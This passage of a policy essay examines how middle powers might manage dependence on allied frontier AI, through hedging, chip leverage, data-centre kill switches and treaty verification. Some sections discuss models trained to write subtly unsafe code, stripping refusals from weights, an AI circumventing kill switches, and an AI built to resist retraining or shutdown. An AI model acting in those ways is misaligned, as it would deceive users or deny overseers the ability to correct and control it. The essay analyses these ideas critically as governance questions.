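Mythos 5 took longer to reach allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it about three months after Anthropic first agreed to provide it, and did not get the newer version 5.1 (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute also did not receive version 5.1 before its launch, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute.

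### Losing access and facing attack

A state that loses access to an ally's AI can fall back on whatever else it has, and its power stations keep running, whereas a state exposed to attack may lose them. A second supplier can make up for lost access, but protection from attack takes defences, a means of retaliation or restraint by the attacker. The law also treats withdrawing access differently from attacking, since a government may generally decide what its companies export but may not use force.

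Dependence on an ally's AI and exposure to attack can each make the other worse. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that AI that finds and repairs flaws helps defenders greatly, but only if they have reliable access to it. Losing access during an attack would do far more harm than the cut-off in June did. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, while Russian troops were driving Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Exposure to attack also weakens a state's position when it negotiates for access, because a government that expects to be attacked soon is likely to accept terms it would otherwise refuse.

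Using an ally's AI can also expose a state's weaknesses. When a foreign electricity company uses an American model to search its software for flaws, the code and any flaws found pass through computers that an American company controls. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Nothing suggests that American agencies have collected information about allies' software flaws this way, but an ally would find it hard to check.

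An ally's AI protects a state much better against third countries than against the ally itself. Suppose a country always gets American models three months late. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so the country would still be about four months ahead of China. But it would stay three months behind the United States, which would also know exactly what the models it had supplied could do.

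### The Vassal's Wager

In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Amadori and colleagues consider an extreme case of this problem, in which the superpowers race for overwhelming military AI. Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. In such a race, a middle power can support one of the superpowers and hope for the best, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

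A middle power's wager on its patron succeeds only if four conditions are met. The patron must win the race, and its rivals must not start a devastating war to prevent that. The patron must also keep control of its own AI and respect its ally's sovereignty once it no longer needs allies. The middle power has little influence over any of these conditions. If each had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones had been, the wager would succeed about 41% of the time.

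The last condition is the hardest to secure, because meeting the others makes it less likely to hold. The United States now has practical reasons to treat its allies well, since they provide bases, soldiers, factories and votes in international bodies. A patron would have fewer such reasons if its machines could replace all of these and its rivals could no longer compete for its allies. If it then demanded territory or a change of government, the ally could not resist, and no other state would be strong enough to help.

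A powerful state may still behave well out of habit or principle, or because its voters insist on it. The United States could have conquered western Europe after 1945 and did not. But it also wanted western Europe's help against the Soviet Union, so the example doesn't show what it would have done without a rival.

Relying on an ally's AI can be a poor option and still be the best one a state has. Chatham House says alignment with a superpower may be the most rational choice for states that face acute threats or have little technical capacity. These states get advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, but they have few alternatives if the superpower's priorities change. A small country next to a hostile army may reasonably worry more about being invaded next year than about how its protector will behave in 2040.

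### Why France built its own bomb

American allies had a similar worry about nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but by the late 1950s Soviet missiles were beginning to threaten American cities. In 1961 President Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

By then France had a bomb. French governments began the work in the 1950s and continued it after the Suez crisis, when American pressure helped force France and Britain out of Egypt. France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and had nuclear bombers in service by 1964. Its strategists accepted that the Soviet Union would always have far more weapons, and wanted only to be able to do more damage than conquering France was worth.

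Britain's nuclear weapons programme helped it regain access to American technology but did not end its dependence on the United States. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 an American law ended the cooperation. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States resumed sharing in 1958. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, the missile Britain had chosen to carry its warheads, and Britain had to negotiate for another.

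The French solution works less well for AI. A small nuclear force can deter a large one because even a few old bombs can destroy a city. AI gives less lasting protection, since a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one misses, and a two-year-old model is already far behind. A national AI would help if an ally withdrew its own, and it could repair a lot of software, but it would do little to stop an attack by a state with much better AI and would not give its owner a way to retaliate.

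The promises also differ in how much the patron risks by keeping them. The United States could lose its own cities by honouring a nuclear guarantee, so allies doubted that it would. Sharing AI is much less dangerous, and the main risk is that a rival will steal it or learn from it. The patron also risks little by withdrawing AI, and can do so at any time.

### Four possible worlds for middle powers

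How much a state loses when an ally cuts it off depends on what it can use instead. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (October 2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues set out four scenarios based on how fast the best AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is. This premium is the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy that fits |
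|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap models well and widely |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt quickly and reform the economy to keep up |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for good access and keep alternatives |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the leader needs |

When the best AI model is only slightly better than ordinary ones, a country gains much more from using ordinary models well than from having access to the best one. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in using models well. When the best model is far better but progress is slow, governments have time to negotiate, and a year-old model is still worth having.

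In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has AI that others cannot easily copy, and the American government has the motive and the means to restrict it. This is the scenario in which a state would most likely gain a military advantage that others cannot counter. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They consider such leverage useful in almost every scenario.

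AI is progressing fast, and the best models currently seem to have a modest advantage on average, with open-weight models about four months behind. But countries most need the best AI to defend their networks, and the United States has already restricted access to AI for that purpose once.

### Building a model alone or together

A state that builds its own model doesn't need permission to use it, but a frontier model is expensive. In June the European Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty" package that aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, or about $49 billion a year, to cover chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software as well as AI. The Commission had not confirmed who would pay when it announced the package. Under the proposal, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

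A pooled project would have more money. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The $3.5 billion that the French developer Mistral was reportedly trying to raise in June would cover about ten days of that spending. But $125 billion is about 0.4% of the roughly $35 trillion that the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce each year.

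Leicht wants a body structured like a private company, with as much freedom as possible and one "czar" from each country to deal with the engineers. He expects the United States to resist, and it might impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or block sales of Nvidia chips. He suggests responding by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need. The project would be weakest at the start, when it had no models of its own and depended most on American chips. If it came close to the frontier, either superpower might also try to sabotage it.

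Members of an alliance that shared an AI would have to agree on who could use it in a war. A rule requiring everyone's consent would protect small members from large ones, but it could also leave a country without help while the others debated. Even so, a small state would probably be safer depending on several partners, none of which could act alone, than on one superpower. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest argument that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can preserve meaningful choices about technology.

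Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that Europe should race. She prefers small, efficient models and asks whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. It probably wouldn't for a hospital or a tax office, but a network under attack is different, because the attacker may be able to break in through a few extra flaws that only they can find.

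### Using models that anyone can download

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own computers. According to the German Marshall Fund, the most capable Chinese models, many of them open-weight, do most of what Fable 5 does. Keeping an open-weight model ready is by far the cheapest way to protect against losing access, and a government that had one ready on 12 June could have kept much of its defensive work going.

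The country still needs chips to run the model, and few countries outside the United States and China have many. Developers could stop publishing their best models, and a country that relied on them would then fall further behind each month. A developer could also train a model to write slightly unsafe code in certain situations, and researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. A country that fears China would have to test a Chinese model very carefully before letting it repair the power grid.

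An open-weight model also gives its user no advantage over others, because attackers can download it too. It therefore mainly helps defenders who repair flaws quickly.

### Chips and lithography machines

Some middle powers control products that AI companies cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines, Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

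This kind of leverage can work even against a superpower. In October 2025 China announced much tighter controls on exports of rare earths, which factories need to make magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export rule, and China suspended its controls in return.

The Netherlands would find such a threat harder to make. ASML builds its light sources in California, so the United States could stop production too. Most of the machines that make American AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a Dutch embargo would hurt other middle powers first. The countries involved would have to act together, and each could gain by making a separate deal with Washington.

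A chip embargo also works slowly. Suppose it cut the growth of the leader's computing power from 50% a year to 20%. The leader would have 20% less than it otherwise would after one year, and about half as much after three. A loss that serious might well persuade a government to restore access to a model, but it would not stop an imminent attack. If the leader's AI learned to design replacements for foreign machines, the middle powers would also have less leverage when they needed it most.

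Leverage can also come from closer ties. Forethought suggests hosting American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access, but the June order applied to the company, so the location of its computers made no difference. Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that building European industry around American AI companies would make Europe more captive. She founded an initiative that promotes European technology, but her warning fits what happened in June.

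### Hedging between the United States and China

A state could also buy from both superpowers. If each supplier has a 10% chance of cutting it off each year, a state with one supplier has a 65% chance of being cut off at least once in a decade. With two independent suppliers, the chance that both cut it off in the same year at some point in the decade is about 10%. Two American companies don't count as independent, since the US government restricted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within two weeks.

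The superpowers may not allow such hedging for long. The Emirati AI company G42 had to give up its Chinese hardware and investments as it moved closer to the United States, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. This pressure is likely to grow if governments come to see AI as decisive in war. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power with this view will want to keep its best systems away from third parties, because its rival might get them that way.

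Hedging would stop working altogether if one superpower gained an uncounterable advantage, because the other's AI would no longer be much of an alternative.

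## Could the leading state be bound not to use its advantage?

In December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. Boris Yeltsin signed for Russia, and in 2014 his successor, Vladimir Putin, seized Crimea. A promise between states holds only while the leaders in power want to keep it or fear the consequences of breaking it. A state with an advantage that others could not counter would have few consequences to fear.

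The leading state might be willing to leave others alone, but its promises wouldn't prove this, because an aggressive government would make the same promises while it waited for its advantage. The state would also have to show that its future leaders would leave others alone.

### What would reassure a rival?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They worry mainly that a rival will attack preventively because it expects the United States to "trample" it, meaning to destroy it as an independent state. They use "restraint" to mean not threatening an adversary's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. A superpower could meet that standard and still black out a small country to get a naval base. It would also have less reason to reassure the small country than a rival, because the small country could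 not start a dangerous war.

A promise not to use the advantage is harder to make credible than an ordinary diplomatic promise. Leaders change, and those who stay may want more once they can have it. Penalties that look severe today may also become trivial as the leading state's economy grows. If the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad as a guarantee, the deposit would equal about 3% of its annual output today, but only 0.3% if AI made its economy ten times larger.

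Patell and Guest use game theory to compare the possible signals. A sacrifice that the government makes regardless of what it does later is no evidence that it is peaceful, because an aggressive government would make it too, and has even more to gain from avoiding a war while it waits. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 500 to an aggressive government and the penalty is 100, it still gains 400 by breaking the promise. A penalty of 500 would deter it, though the rival still wouldn't know whether the government was peaceful or only deterred.

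Public opinion is unlikely to impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have lost most of their ability to do so.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it doubts that such an advantage is possible or that the United States would get it, as any real rival would. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 units of value if the United States violated its sovereignty and 300 by starting a war now. It fights only if it thinks the chance of violation is above 30%. Say it sees a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it to violate the rival's sovereignty. The overall chance is 34%, so the rival attacks. If the last figure alone falls to 60%, the overall chance is 29%, and the rival waits. If the rival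 were certain of the first two, the United States would have to bring the last below 30%.

The United States could soon appoint cautious people to the top military posts, require presidents to consult Congress before a first strike, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be too weak, but several together might be enough. The consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-run attack, which could involve no soldiers and end within an hour.

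Patell and Guest also describe three stronger mechanisms, which they consider far outside what any American government would accept today.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps chips in another country, uses them remotely and loses them if it attacks | It might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons fire only after an enemy attack, or only inside a set area | It might trick the sensors or keep other weapons |
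| Automatic degradation | A detected first strike locks or destroys American military assets | A false alarm could set it off |

Limiting where a weapon works is the most practical of these ideas, because the weapon only has to detect its own location, while a shield against first strikes has to determine who started the war. But a rival would still need to know that the United States had no unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

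Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival that was sure of both American dominance and American hostility, but could help with a rival that was unsure. That seems right, and it means these measures would work better before any state had the advantage than afterwards.

### AI that refuses to help crush other states

A promise would be more reliable if the AI itself enforced it. A plan for middle powers by a Britain-based author at Forethought relies on this idea. It starts from the possibility that American superintelligence leaves all other countries far behind, perhaps with the United States producing 99% of world output.

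In the first stage of the proposal, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is still advancing. The United States needs their chips, factories and diplomatic support against China, so they should insist on the same access to AI as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They should also keep any nuclear deterrent they have. Their demand for access is credible only if they have an alternative to the United States, and according to the proposal, the only one is China. US allies would have to be ready to sell China the chips and chipmaking machines they now sell to the United States.

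In the second stage, middle powers use that leverage to ensure that superintelligence, when it comes, refuses to help the United States or China crush them. The United States could become as rich as it liked, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. According to the proposal, either stage might be enough by itself, because countries that stayed strong would not need the AI's protection, and countries with that protection could safely fall behind.

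In the optimistic version, the United States gives up only conquests it does not want, and in return other countries cooperate and leave its data centres alone. The plan would also restore a check that automation removes, the ability of soldiers to refuse orders. East German forces did not shoot at the Leipzig marchers in 1989, and an AI that refused unlawful orders could protect other countries in the same way.

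The author also raises the most serious objection to the plan, which is that the United States would be truly bound only if it were unable to attack however hard it tried. It could not retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to the data centre. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which might seem insane to most Americans. Other countries would also struggle to check that it had happened. Inspecting the AI's training would not be enough, because they would need to know whether people and other AIs together could overpower it, which the author compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

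This objection seems decisive against the strict version of the plan. Preventing anyone from retraining the AI to attack would also prevent them from retraining it to correct a mistake, and Patell and Guest note that researchers often treat the ability to change an AI's goals as essential for preventing accidents. Smaller countries would gain little in Pettit's terms, because they would now be subject to a machine's unchecked power.

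A weaker version, in which the AI refuses until somebody retrains it, might cause only a short delay, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The rule would also have to carry over each time one AI helped to build the next. If it had a 95% chance of carrying over each time, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten generations. And an AI that refused to plan an attack might still do research that made one possible, such as improving the sensors that find submarines.

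Someone would also have to decide what respecting sovereignty means. An AI that followed the African Union's position would refuse to enter a foreign power grid at all, while one that followed Britain's might enter it and wait. If American companies wrote the rule, they would probably choose a reading their government could accept. A strict rule could also stop the AI from helping to end a genocide that a government was carrying out in its own country.

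The author expects any real handover of power to be gradual, with no clear point at which people can no longer take it back. The author urges middle powers to start pressing now, while they still have leverage. They could ask to see the rules for AI used by the American government and argue that military AI should obey international law. These requests would not bind a determined president, but a published rule would give officials, judges and engineers something to cite when they objected, and its removal would be a warning to other countries.

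### Letting allies disable the data centres

Forethought's plan includes a cruder safeguard, credited to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Allies would supply chips in return for access to the best AI, and would hold "kill switches" for American data centres. If the United States withdrew access once it had superintelligence, the allies could destroy the computers. The author also mentions the related idea of putting data centres where they would be easy to attack, such as in space.

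The escrow scheme is a milder form of the same idea, since the country hosting the chips could seize or destroy them. The leading state would have to capture the chips and attack its victim at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

Either arrangement would impose a large penalty without depending on anyone's goodwill. The United States had about five times China's AI computing power in May 2025. If switches could shut off nine-tenths of the American computing power, using them would leave the United States with half as much as China. That ought to make any president hesitate. But the American government might doubt that its allies would ever use the switches, since most would not want China in the lead either and their own hospitals and banks would probably depend on the same data centres.

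The number of countries holding switches would matter too. If ten allies each had one, and each had a 1% chance a year of using it by mistake or after being hacked, the chance of at least one such use would be almost 10% a year. Requiring six of the ten to agree would make accidents much rarer, but the United States could then prevent the switches from being used against it by winning over only five allies.

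The switches also would not disable drones or missiles that the AI had already designed. The leading state could build secret data centres, or use its AI to find a way round the switches before it broke the agreement. The switches might protect allies while the United States still depended on visible data centres, but not indefinitely.

### What a treaty could limit

Arms control works best with things inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equally conclusive test of what an AI model might do.

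A treaty could focus on chips, which are at least physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts one. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs of more than 10^22 operations and ban runs of more than 10^24. The ban's threshold is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train.

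The treaty would also require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in monitored buildings. If each H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level but could pass the lower threshold in a week. Small violations would therefore be easy to hide.

Finding the chips would take customs records, satellite images, electricity data, informers and surprise inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws partly on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. For AI, completeness is harder to check than correctness, because it means showing that no secret data centre exists.

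Better methods would gradually weaken any limit on computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in just over four years, which the treaty would allow. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an informal post on the LessWrong forum, calls this bad news for agreements based on monitoring chips. A reply points out that the company's most powerful models may have used more.

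For this reason the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues dislike doing so but see no alternative. They think inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), it also helps inspectors that researchers need chips to test their ideas, but AI will probably automate much of the research. Inspectors could then still count the chips, but they would have fewer people to interview.

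A treaty could instead slow AI research without stopping it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power. In its example, research on making AI more capable takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. Dean and Larsen think basic disclosure would be too easy to cheat on, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

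OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warned that the measure has drawbacks, including that it leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

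Limits on military uses would be even harder to check. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

### Why would the leader sign?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States may not need an agreement if export controls and strong security preserve its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the United States would give up that lead. They believe leaders would find the political will if they understood how extreme the risks of superintelligence were, but that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough. They mainly fear losing control of superintelligence, though they think a halt could also appeal to people who worry more about war or mass unemployment. They estimate that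 if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A simple calculation shows how much the fear of losing control of AI could change a state's decision to race. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth −200, and a treaty that holds is worth zero. The state should race only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Now add a 10% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which would lower every state's payoff by 1,000. This reduces the average payoff from racing by 100, so even a state that was certain to win would do no better than under the treaty. A leading state that was sure of winning and unafraid of losing control would need some other reason to sign, such as avoiding a war with its rivals.

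The draft would leave states unequal. The United States and China would start as the only members of its executive council, and the coalition could pressure countries that refused to join, first with sanctions and then by disrupting their AI projects. A small country would be safer from a single dominant power, but it would have to accept inspections under rules that two superpowers controlled.

### The Baruch Plan and the ABM Treaty

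The United States once offered to give up its monopoly on a decisive weapon. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority could inspect any country, and no state could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

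The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed later. The American plan would have required Soviet scientists to stop their work while the United States still had its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. The American plan had failed by the end of the year. An AI treaty would face the same problem of who goes first if one state already had superintelligence.

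The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did better, partly because neither superpower had a missile shield that worked. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to 100 at one. Each side agreed to leave itself open to the other's missiles. Each could verify most of the other's compliance by satellite, because interceptor sites and large radars are hard to hide. In 1983 the United States found a huge radar in Siberia that broke the rules, and the Soviet government later admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

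The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed protection from terrorists and from hostile states that had a few missiles. The Soviet Union was gone by then, and Russia was much weaker. Putin called the decision a mistake but could not prevent it. Russia still had a large nuclear arsenal, and in 2018 he presented new weapons, including the Poseidon underwater drone, as a response. A country facing an advantage it could not counter would get six months' warning from such a clause, but would have no arsenal to fall back on.

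Governments have also left activities out of treaties when they could not agree on how to check them. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. An AI treaty negotiated in the same way would probably cover large data centres and leave out research and military software.

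### The case for leaving the leader unbound

Some people oppose the leading state binding itself if it is a democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks the free world must win the race, and Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to stay ahead. A treaty that others could secretly break would restrain only the side that complied, and an American AI that refused to attack might face a Chinese AI that would. American restraint would therefore be safest for smaller countries if China accepted similar limits, a possibility that Patell and Guest leave for future research.

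Others fear that equality between great powers could be dangerous. Forethought's author concedes that a world with several strong powers is more prone to war and reckless competition, and less able to control technologies that favour attackers, such as engineered germs. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that the American lead after the Cold War made peace more likely because no other state could hope to challenge it.

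Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. He argued that its lead had prevented wars between great powers but had not stopped it from fighting much weaker states, such as Iraq and Serbia. Those wars are the more relevant precedent for the countries most exposed to an advantage they cannot counter.

Trusting a democracy also assumes that it will remain one. The people who controlled a decisive AI could use it against their own voters, and a Forethought paper warns that if one state dominated the world and its political system failed, everyone would suffer. The best argument against binding the leader is therefore that a poorly enforced treaty could leave its honest members worse off than no treaty. But this is a reason to insist on inspections and to start with limits that inspectors can check.

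### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term, while China calls them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

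Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

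Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on one military limit, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

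The agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it would do little for a country that was deliberately threatened. A president who ordered an AI to shut down another country's power grid would meet the requirement for human involvement. Compliance would also be hard to check, because neither the United States nor China can easily see whether a human is giving the orders inside the other's command centres.
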